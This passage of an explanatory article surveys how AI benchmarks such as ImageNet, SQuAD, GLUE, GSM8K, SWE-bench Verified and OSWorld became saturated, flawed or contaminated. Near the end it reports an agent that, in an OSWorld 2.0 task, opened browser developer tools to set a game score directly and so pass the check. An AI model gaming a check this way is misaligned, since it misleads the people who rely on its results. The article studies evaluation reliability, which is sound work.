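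Kimi K3 was less consistent, scoring 57.4 percent on an average run and 17.6 percent when all 20 runs had to succeed. The gap between the two models was 9 points on the first measure and 30 points on the second. Developers could therefore restore some of a benchmark's ability to distinguish between agents that all score near 90 percent by reporting repeated success.

Computer-use agents show a similar pattern. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. It completed about 78 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 percent in all ten runs. They note that some agents now score above the human baseline on OSWorld, which is another reason not to equate human-level performance with a solved benchmark.

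Some of this inconsistency comes from the tasks. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make the conditions for success explicit, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45 to 58 percent. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the same measure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61 to 56 percent. Live websites often change their appearance, so the results of repeated runs on them would reflect changes in the websites as well as the agent's inconsistency.

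*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that an agent can succeed every time and still be unpredictable in other ways, such as the steps it takes or the money it spends. Both matter to a company that has to audit an agent's work or set a budget for it.

Having people grade eight full runs of Online-Mind2Web would cost $24,500 at Careerflow's prices. A model judge would be cheaper, but its errors would accumulate over the runs. If it wrongly rejected 2 percent of successful attempts at random, a faultless agent would appear to fail at least one of its eight attempts on 15 percent of the tasks.

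## What did the saturated image, reading and arithmetic benchmarks show?

Several older benchmarks were saturated before web agents existed. Researchers later checked whether the models had acquired the skill being tested, usually by building a new test of the same skill and running the same models on it. Models that have the skill should score about as well as before, while those that adapted to the old test items or rely on a shortcut should score worse, provided the new test doesn't reward the same adaptation or shortcut.

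### New photographs for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that a model has to sort into 1,000 classes, such as "school bus" or "pier". Developers usually report accuracy on 50,000 of the images. AlexNet, the neural network that began the deep learning boom in 2012, got 56.5 percent of them right, and the best model of 2018 got 82.9 percent. Developers had compared models on the same images throughout those years, so some of the rise could have been overfitting to them.

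Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new version of the test set by following the original procedure. They collected photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the source of the original images. At least ten crowdworkers looked at each photograph and selected it if it showed the class in question. The researchers then chose 10,000 images that workers had selected about as often as the original ones.

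Every model did worse on the new test set, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one point, which is too small to explain these drops.

It doesn't look like overfitting either. Overfitting should hurt the latest models most, because their developers had the most results from the old images to build on. Their lead over older models should therefore shrink on new images. Instead, the best model's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points. The ranking also changed little, with the top model slipping to third place and AlexNet staying in 64th. A straight line fits the results well:

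new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones. The researchers concede that their test could not detect overfitting that raised every model's score by the same amount.

They suggest two reasons why years of reuse did so little damage. Researchers tend to build on a result only if it beats the previous best, which limits how much the test images can influence their choices. And models that learn from the same images by similar methods may be so alike that there are few ways to fit the test by accident. The second reason probably applies less to web agents, because a developer can write a fix for a single website.

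The same team also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. On the new images, the best model's score fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, and the weakest model's fell from 85.6 to 73.1 percent. The best model lost the fewest points, but because it had started so close to 100 percent, that small drop nearly tripled its error rate, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent. The weakest model's error rate did not quite double.

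Accuracy probably fell because the new photographs were harder. Recht and colleagues made two other versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool, and the models' average accuracy depended heavily on how clear-cut the images were. It was 2.1 points higher than on the original test for the images that workers had selected most often, but 11.8 points lower for the version that matched the original selection rates. This one filtering decision moved the scores by 14 points, roughly the range of scores among all the convolutional networks (the standard type of image model at the time) that came after AlexNet.

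### New labels for the old photographs

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues kept the photographs and replaced the labels. ImageNet has one label per image, even if the picture shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard, all of which are classes. It also has near-duplicate classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They also note that a later paper traced the drop on the rebuilt test to a statistical bias accidentally introduced by the rebuilding.

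Beyer and colleagues had six models propose labels for each image. If all six models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each proposed label. A model's answer then counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

Between ResNet-152, a model from 2016, and Noisy Student, one of the best in 2020, accuracy rose by 10.1 points on the old labels but only 5.8 on the new ones. A one-point gain on the old labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. The original labels scored 90.02 percent when graded against the new ones, slightly below the best two models.

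Some models had apparently learned which label the labellers tended to choose when several were correct. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label on 29.9 percent of these pictures, but Noisy Student matched it on 71.1 percent. Part of this gap may be reasonable, since a person would probably also name the computer before the keyboard. But the best models matched the original label more often than random choice would across most of the 253 ambiguous classes the researchers examined.

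Recht and colleagues could not have found this problem because they used the original method. Their new labels came from the same kind of search and crowdwork, so a model that had learned the labellers' habits kept its advantage.

The progress was still mostly real. When people reviewed the models' remaining errors, they found steadily fewer clear mistakes as the models got stronger.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much more thorough relabelling by seven trained annotators, who could consult models' suggestions. About 12 percent of the original labels are wrong, counting the 3.8 percent of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show more than one class. The table gives some of the results, excluding images that show no class. The last two columns cover only images with a single class and use the new labels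 for grading.

| Model | All images, old labels | All images, new labels | Images whose old label was right | Images whose old label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% |

EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels, is far ahead of the general-purpose models GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL on images where those labels are right, and well behind them where the labels are wrong. The full results suggest that EVA-02 learned some of ImageNet's labeling errors. It matched the old label on about 43,940 images. At most 42,570 of those labels were acceptable, so it repeated the wrong label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images whose old label was wrong, or a third. With 1,000 classes to choose from, that can't be chance. The annotators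 were not wildlife experts, so a few of the labels they rejected may have been right, but probably not enough to explain the whole overlap.

So models did learn to recognize objects in photographs, but some also learned the mistakes in one set of labels. Volkov and colleagues say that most researchers still report accuracy on the 2012 labels, and estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images in the rebuilt test are mislabeled.

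### SQuAD and the misleading sentence

The reading benchmarks look worse. SQuAD, released in 2016, has about 108,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. Its main score, F1, measures how well the words in the model's answer overlap with the reference answer. By mid-2017, the best system scored 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that the systems were searching for words similar to those in the question. They tested this by adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph. A program changed key words in the question so that it was about something else, then combined the altered question with a made-up answer to form the sentence. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

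In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. When the paragraph also included a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

The average score of 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4, while the human score fell from 92.6 to 79.5. These figures exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the program tried up to five sentences per question and kept the one that lowered the score most. With a single sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the systems averaged 46.6, still almost 29 points below their original average.

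The order of the systems changed too. A combination of several BiDAF models led another system, DCR, by almost 11 points on ordinary paragraphs, but trailed it 34.2 to 37.8 on paragraphs altered to contain a decoy.

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) explains why the trick works. It measured how much each word in a question influenced a later system's answer, and found that some essential words had little influence. For example, in a question about whose place someone called Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV, the word "Super" hardly mattered. A decoy tended to fail if it lacked a word the system relied on.

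The original SQuAD scores were accurate for ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs, which contain few sentences written to mislead. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) tested systems on new questions without decoys and found no sign that they had overfitted to SQuAD's test questions, just as Recht and colleagues had found for ImageNet. But the systems, which had trained on Wikipedia text, scored lower on text from other sources, and much lower on two of the new test sets, while people's scores stayed much steadier.

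In response, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced a harder version of SQuAD. It added more than 50,000 questions that crowdworkers had written to look answerable but that the accompanying paragraph does not answer, so a system also had to recognize when to give no answer. One strong system scored 86 on the old version and 66 on the new one, where people scored 89.5. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) mentions a 2019 system that scored 83 on the new version, so the gap to people had shrunk from 23 points to under 7 in about a year.

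### GLUE and the word-overlap rule

GLUE, introduced in 2018, combines nine tests of English comprehension into one average score. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and Google's BERT scored 80.2. By July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE's release, the best system scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special expertise.

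GLUE's own diagnostic set gave reason to doubt the benchmark's high scores. Experts wrote the set to test particular features of language, such as double negation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.80 and the best systems 0.42. On some features, the systems did no better than guessing.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, identified one of the shortcuts behind such results. They studied MNLI, the natural language inference part of GLUE, where a system has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that systems predicted the second sentence followed from the first whenever all of its words appeared there. In MNLI's training data, this rule gives the right answer for 2,158 of the 2,419 pairs it applies to, or 89 percent, so a system that learns the rule gains little in training from learning anything better.

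HANS is a set of 30,000 new sentence pairs, generated from templates, that tests the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The rule works for half the pairs and fails for the other half. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctors" but doesn't imply it.

BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI. On HANS, BERT and three older systems were nearly always right when the rule worked. When it failed, their accuracy was mostly below 10 percent, although guessing would have given 50. BERT got every pair wrong when the second sentence only swapped the subject and the object. On a sample of HANS, crowdworkers got 76 percent right and linguists 97 percent. The pairs are a little tricky, but the crowdworkers made mistakes about equally often whether the rule worked or failed, so they were not following it.

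McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8 percent. BERT now did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. The standard test could barely distinguish a system that followed the rule from one that had mostly stopped. (Some of the improvement came from learning the templates. When the researchers left certain sentence types out of the extra data, BERT handled some of them correctly and got others completely wrong.)

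### SuperGLUE and the human baseline

Wang and colleagues launched SuperGLUE in May 2019, when GLUE was nearly saturated. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six more, choosing tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but systems at the time could not.

SuperGLUE lasted less than two years by the same measure. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, reported that Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3, against 89.8 for people. *DeBERTa* (2020) called this a milestone but added that the model was "by no means" as good as people at understanding language.

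A half-point lead also means little if the human score is unreliable. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), SuperGLUE's makers measured human performance on several tasks by hiring crowdworkers, giving them 30 practice examples, and taking the majority vote of five workers on 100 test items. At around 90 percent accuracy, 100 items give a margin of error of about six points. Even if they had measured all eight tasks this way, the average would be uncertain by about two points, four times DeBERTa's lead. The score also reflects the combined votes of five briefly trained workers, which may be more accurate than one such worker but less accurate than one careful reader.

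The old language tests still contain shortcuts, or at least something other than comprehension that helps models pass. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) removes all the nouns from the MNLI sentences, which should make many of the pairs impossible to judge. GPT-4o scores 81.5 percent on the intact pairs. Without the nouns, it keeps 56 percent of its advantage over guessing, for an accuracy of about 60 percent where guessing gives 33. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer model, keeps 49 percent of its advantage, and RoBERTa, an older model trained on MNLI's own training data, keeps 72 percent.

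Some of that is legitimate, because a word like "not" can determine the answer without any nouns. The rest could come from shortcuts or from test items the models saw in training, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two. But the newer models seem to depend less than RoBERTa on such clues in MNLI.

### New arithmetic problems

By June 2024, the best models scored over 95 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021. The questions were on the internet, which models learn from, so the models may have seen them during training.

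Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a new set of 1,205 problems called GSM1k. People wrote every problem without help from language models, and other people solved each one independently. The researchers discarded every problem where the two answers differed. They also matched the problems to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers.

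They made unusually careful checks that the new problems were not harder, which is exactly what had complicated the ImageNet result:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20.
- In 15 minutes, people solved 4.4 of the new problems on average and 4.1 of the old ones.
- Two models that predate GSM8K, and so can't have learned from it, did about equally well on both sets.

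The table shows some of the results.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | −3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
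| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |

At scores around 80 percent, a change of up to about three points could be due to chance. The leading models therefore show no measurable drop, but several of the smaller ones clearly do. Nearly every version in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, which is more convincing than any single result. Math-Shepherd was less than three points behind Mistral Large on GSM8K but ten points behind on the new problems.

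Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored six points lower than on GSM8K but still solved half of the new problems, none of which it could have seen before. Its GSM8K score was inflated, but most of it reflected real arithmetic ability.

Leaked test questions explain only part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce the text of GSM8K's questions. This likelihood should be higher if the model was trained on them. Models with a higher likelihood tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, for example, had one of the largest drops but a fairly low likelihood. A developer can also overfit to GSM8K without a leak, by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

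The leading models may have kept performing well because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because a model that can do the arithmetic doesn't need to remember the answers. The researchers favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of overfitting, and it would be odd for the company to have filtered leaked questions out of the training data for only its largest model.

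All these results date from 2024. GSM1k's makers promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, because they expected school arithmetic to be too easy by then to compare new models. Once the problems are public, models can learn from them as easily as from GSM8K, and a new check would need new problems. Cleaning up the GSM8K problems also helped for a while. In 2025, the resulting test, GSM8K-Platinum, separated two models that had tied on the original.

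### How common was near-saturation?

ImageNet, SQuAD and GLUE are famous, so they may not be typical. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in image and language processing from Papers With Code, a website that tracked published scores. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), they conclude that a large share "quickly trended towards near-saturation".

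That conclusion rests on far fewer than 3,765 benchmarks. About half had results from fewer than three points in time, which is too little to show a trend. The researchers could sort the curves by shape only if a benchmark had at least five record scores over at least a year, and 654 benchmarks qualified. Some of these use several measures, so there were 1,079 curves:

- 460 (43 percent) rose fairly steadily.
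- 378 (35 percent) rose early and then flattened.
- 241 (22 percent) stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

Around a third of the curves therefore flattened early, but their shape doesn't show whether the cause was saturation, stagnation or a loss of interest among researchers. Ott and colleagues had no independent estimate of the ceiling for most benchmarks, so they compared each score with the best one on record. A flat curve doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark is saturated, because the 241 curves that jumped late had also looked finished for a time.

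The requirement of five records could bias the result in either direction. It excludes benchmarks that one or two models saturated right away, as well as those where nobody tried to improve the results. From a check of 20 datasets, the researchers estimated that the website had captured only about a third of all record results. The data also end in 2022, before most current language models. The later study of 60 text benchmarks, which classed 29 as highly saturated, used a different definition, so comparing the two shares doesn't show whether saturation has become more common.

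### What each fresh test could detect

The height of a score was a poor guide to what lay behind it. The table compares one high-scoring system from each check.

| Benchmark and system | What the researchers changed | Original score | Score on the fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, best model of 2018 | New images, same recipe | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, Noisy Student | New labels, same images | 88.4% | 90.6% |
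| SQuAD, ReasoNet (several models combined) | One misleading sentence added | 81.1 | 39.4 |
| MNLI, BERT | Pairs on which word overlap misleads | 84% | Mostly far below 50% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | New problems, similar difficulty | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K, Math-Shepherd | New problems, similar difficulty | 82.6% | 75.4% |

Even a change in score needs interpreting. The best ImageNet model lost more points than Math-Shepherd, but the evidence of overfitting is much stronger for Math-Shepherd. All the ImageNet models' scores dropped, which suggests that the new images were harder, whereas on GSM1k some models' scores dropped and others' did not. This difference was visible because many models were run on the fresh test. Noisy Student's score rose after relabelling, but the relabelling still showed that some of the recent progress had come from models learning the labellers' habits.

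Testing a model on new items made by the same procedure can show whether it has adapted to particular test items, but not whether it uses a shortcut that the procedure allows, because the shortcut works on the new items too. BERT would have done well on a thousand new MNLI pairs from the same crowdworkers. To expose the word-overlap rule, researchers had to suspect it and write pairs on which it fails.

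The same limit applies to web tasks. Testing on 643 new tasks written by WebVoyager's method could reveal whether an agent's developers had tuned it to the old ones. But an agent that only searches Google would probably still complete about half of the new tasks.

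## What happened when coding and computer-use benchmarks filled up?

The image, reading and arithmetic benchmarks compare a model's answer with a stored one, while agent benchmarks have to grade finished work, such as a repaired program or the state of a desktop. Two of the best-known agent benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and OSWorld, which tests operating a desktop computer. The best scores on both rose to over 80 percent in about two years. People had checked the tasks in both by hand before release, but serious faults were still found.

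### Repairing software

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a problem report on the code-sharing site GitHub that a developer later resolved. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the repair. After the agent edits the files, the benchmark runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and passes after the developer's repair. The second set passes both before and after the repair, so it catches edits that break something else. The agent has to pass every test in both sets.

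The project's developers wrote the hidden tests for one particular repair, so other good repairs can fail them. In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a setting called "copy" has no effect. The developers had decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they agreed on in a discussion the agent can't read.

OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for serious problems. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported such a problem. This removed 68.3 percent of the tasks, probably including some good ones, as OpenAI acknowledges. In August 2024 it published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

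GPT-4o completed 33.2 percent of the 500 selected tasks, compared with 16 percent of the full benchmark. The selection was somewhat easier, since more than 90 percent of its tasks would take an experienced developer less than an hour. But success rates also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, so removing faulty tasks must explain part of the difference.

By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 percent, but it had risen only six points in the previous six months.

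### Tests that rejected correct repairs

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI had run its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these, and another team checked the problems they found. They judged that 59.4 percent of the 138, or 82 tasks, had serious faults:

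- 49 had tests that were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the repair.
- 26 had tests that were too wide and checked for things the task description didn't mention.
- 7 had other problems.

One of the narrow tests is for a task about pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. One of the wide tests is for a task from the mathematics library sympy. The developers fixed three faults at once, and the hidden tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

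The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of all 500. The full share could be higher, because OpenAI reports no similar review of the other 362 tasks, some of which may have faults that o3 happened to get past. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives the group's earlier, lower estimate of 5 to 10 percent. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still maintains its own 484-task version.

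If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score on the benchmark would be 83.6 percent. An agent that scored 80.9 percent would then have completed almost 97 percent of the sound tasks.

### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test material during training. OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

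OpenAI looked for more cases by having GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to make them reveal what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix when given a short piece of one issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the issue and the fix from only a task's identifier.

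This is good evidence that the models had been trained on some of the material. It is much weaker evidence of how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were contaminated or estimate the points gained. GPT-5 also had the answers while it was asking the questions, so it could have revealed some of them, although OpenAI used a second judge to check for this. And because Django's code and release notes are widely available online, a model could have learned about "edit_only" without being trained on SWE-bench.

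OpenAI recommended that developers instead report results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. OpenAI's tests found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

OpenAI may have had a commercial motive, because a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Clauday's blog post *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* reports that the same model scored only 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro. The Pro tasks are also harder, just as Online-Mind2Web's tasks were harder than WebVoyager's, so the lower score doesn't establish the post's conclusion that "half the apparent skill was leakage". New tasks matched to the old ones in difficulty, like the arithmetic problems in GSM1k, would provide better evidence.

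### A partial defence

Dong, Zhan and Hu argue that SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best agents, though it still has tasks left for them to solve. The top ten scores on the official leaderboard spanned 3.6 points in September 2026, down from 19.2 two years earlier, and no two differed significantly. But the agents fail different tasks, and together the ten solve 91 percent, well above the best individual score.

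Ninety-one percent of the 500 tasks is 455, but OpenAI's audit found 82 tasks faulty, which leaves only 418 others. Agents were therefore able to pass at least 37 of the faulty tasks. Either they guessed the unstated requirements, which OpenAI's engineers had thought extremely difficult at best, or they remembered them. Guessing would mean that the audit overstated the damage, while remembering would support OpenAI's worry about contamination.

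The answer also affects whether the benchmark is saturated or only stagnant, in Akhtar and colleagues' terms. Scores of 76 to 80 percent are close to a ceiling of 84 percent but far from one of 91 percent or more.

The tests are also too lenient. Dong, Zhan and Hu report that stricter tests, written by other researchers, reject 17.7 percent of the median agent's previously accepted repairs. At that rate, a score of 78 percent would fall to about 64 percent. The stricter tests also shrink the group of agents tied for first place from 23 to five. Better grading of the same tasks therefore restored some of the benchmark's ability to separate agents, although most neighbours on the leaderboard remained tied.

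### Operating a desktop computer

In OSWorld, an agent receives an instruction and a virtual computer running Linux, often with a file or program already open. One task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. The agent writes short Python commands to move the mouse and type, and when it stops, a program checks whether the computer is in the required state. OSWorld has 369 tasks, but most developers leave out eight that need a Google account. People typically took two minutes per task.

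When the OSWorld benchmark appeared in April 2024, the best model completed 12.24 percent of the tasks and people completed 72.36 percent, according to the OSU NLP Group's *OSWorld* page. The human testers were college students, some of whom probably had to learn unfamiliar programs during the test.

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing the benchmark. Users still reported about 300 problems, and about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repaired version, released in July 2025, and concludes that reliable grading takes far more work than the group had imagined.

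Some tasks had broken because websites had changed. A network speed test had removed its button for exporting results, and several shops had started to block bots. Other faults had been there from the start. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the original check did not allow for both ways of treating the blank line between them. XLANG Lab also found that developers had been altering tasks privately, much as WebVoyager's users did, and had little reason to report the faults they found.

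Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after these repairs and still found serious errors in about 10 percent of the tasks. The check for one car rental task requires a noon pickup that isn't in the instructions. Another task is to zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit", but an agent passes even if it makes the page too small to read. One of the two reviewers examined every task and the other only a random sample, so the 10 percent is a careful judgement rather than an exact count.

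The review also questions what the scores measure. About 15 percent of the tasks need only typed commands, and in another 30 percent an agent can replace much of the clicking with a script. An agent could therefore gain many points by getting better at programming. XLANG Lab had also altered another 10 percent of the instructions since the July repair, so part of any rise in scores could come from easier or clearer tasks.

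Simular (2025), which makes computer agents, announced in December 2025 that its Agent S had beaten people with a score of 72.6 percent. That was 0.24 points, or less than one task, above the score set by the students, who had worked on the unrepaired version of the benchmark. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5 percent, and the review site CodingFleet lists 85.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.

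These scores may be close to the ceiling. An agent at 83.5 percent fails about 60 of 361 tasks. If the error rate Epoch AI reported still held and every faulty task caused correct work to be marked wrong, about 36 of those failures would be due to benchmark errors. Some of the errors make tasks easier, though, and XLANG Lab may have fixed others since.

### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026 XLANG Lab and its collaborators published a much harder successor, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). It has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and looking up an employee's details in an earlier report. An email that changes the claim can arrive while the agent is working, and the agent should ask a simulated user if the evidence is inconsistent.

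The design avoids several of the old problems. XLANG Lab hosts copies of 31 websites, so the sites stay the same and can't block the agent. Two people independently completed every task, and the team also ran strong agents to look for ways to cheat and for valid solutions that the checks rejected.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The best agent at release, Claude Opus 4.8, passed every checkpoint on 20.6 percent of the tasks and earned an average of 54.8 percent of the available points. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 13.0 and 49.5 percent.

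The difference between the two measures is large because one mistake is enough to prevent an agent from fully completing a long task. An agent with an independent 97.5 percent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would fully complete only about half of its tasks. Typical mistakes were forgetting a stated condition, missing a message that arrived during the work and submitting without checking the result. In XLANG Lab's comparison of models by task length, no model fully completed any task that the lab expected to take a person more than 163 minutes.

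### What the August scores counted

On 28 August 2026, Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) announced a "73% success rate" on OSWorld 2.0 for the company's agent Sai. (The title reflects a later update.) That figure includes partial credit, and the comparable figure from June is 54.8 percent. Comparing it with June's 20.6 percent, which counts only fully completed tasks, would wrongly suggest that the best score had more than tripled in two months. Sai fully completed 28.25 percent of the tasks, about eight tasks more than Claude Opus 4.8 had. With only 108 tasks in the benchmark, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

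The table shows both measures for several agents. The results come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, from Steel.dev and from Simular.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial credit | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's creators |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | Snorkel AI |
| Sai, August | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI |
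| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with changed tasks and grading |
| Sai, October | 41.7% | 77.3% | Simular, on OSWorld 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Not stated; apparently on OSWorld 2.1 |

Full completion has roughly doubled since June, but some of the increase comes from changes to the test. Snorkel AI lists two results for Claude Opus 5 at each of five effort settings, and the full-completion rates in each pair differ by 3 to 13 points. The higher result at the maximum setting has the same partial score that Simular quotes for Opus 5 on version 2.1, which suggests that the benchmark's revision caused the differences. Sai also gained 13 points between August and October, when it moved to the new version.

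Outsiders have little means of sorting this out. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the official leaderboard was not updated between 25 June and early September, so most later scores come from developers. OpenAI used an offline subset of the tasks. Simular and Snorkel AI both contributed to the benchmark, and Simular also sells the agent it tested. The figures differ even for a single model. Steel.dev gives 41.7 percent full completion for Claude Fable 5.1, while Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a report on a talk by the benchmark's lead author, Mengqi Yuan, puts it above 45 percent.

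Steel.dev ranks agents by partial credit, which is better for comparing agents that rarely finish a task. Epoch AI charts full completion, which is closer to what a user needs. In its best listed run, Claude Opus 5 earned an average of about 60 percent of the credit on the tasks it did not complete, but an expense claim that is 60 percent right may be useless.

### Why checking before release wasn't enough

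Checking the tasks did help. OpenAI's reviewers rejected more than two thirds of the original SWE-bench tasks, and the later audit found faults in about a sixth of those they kept. The two reviews used different standards, so the improvement can't be measured exactly, but it was probably large.

Most of the remaining faults were hard for a reviewer to foresee. Reviewers compare a test with the solutions they can think of, but agents make thousands of attempts, including correct ones that nobody had thought of. Reviewers can then look for faults in the tasks that agents failed, which is how OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for its audit. Developers can use a list of requirements such as the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to decide what to check, but they won't have those attempts until agents have run the benchmark.

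Agents also find unexpected ways to pass. One OSWorld 2.0 task is to reach a target score in Chrome's built-in dinosaur game. Simular reports that Claude Opus 4.7 gave up playing, opened the browser's developer tools and set the score directly. The original check passed this attempt, although the benchmark's creators had looked for such loopholes. The current check gives no credit to any attempt that uses those tools.

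### How long a harder version lasts

Harder versions spread the scores out again. In CodingFleet's figures from June 2026, the scores of Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro span 9 points on OSWorld-Verified and 26 points on SWE-bench Pro. CodingFleet is a secondary source, and the developers may have used different harnesses, but different harnesses alone are unlikely to explain a 26-point gap.

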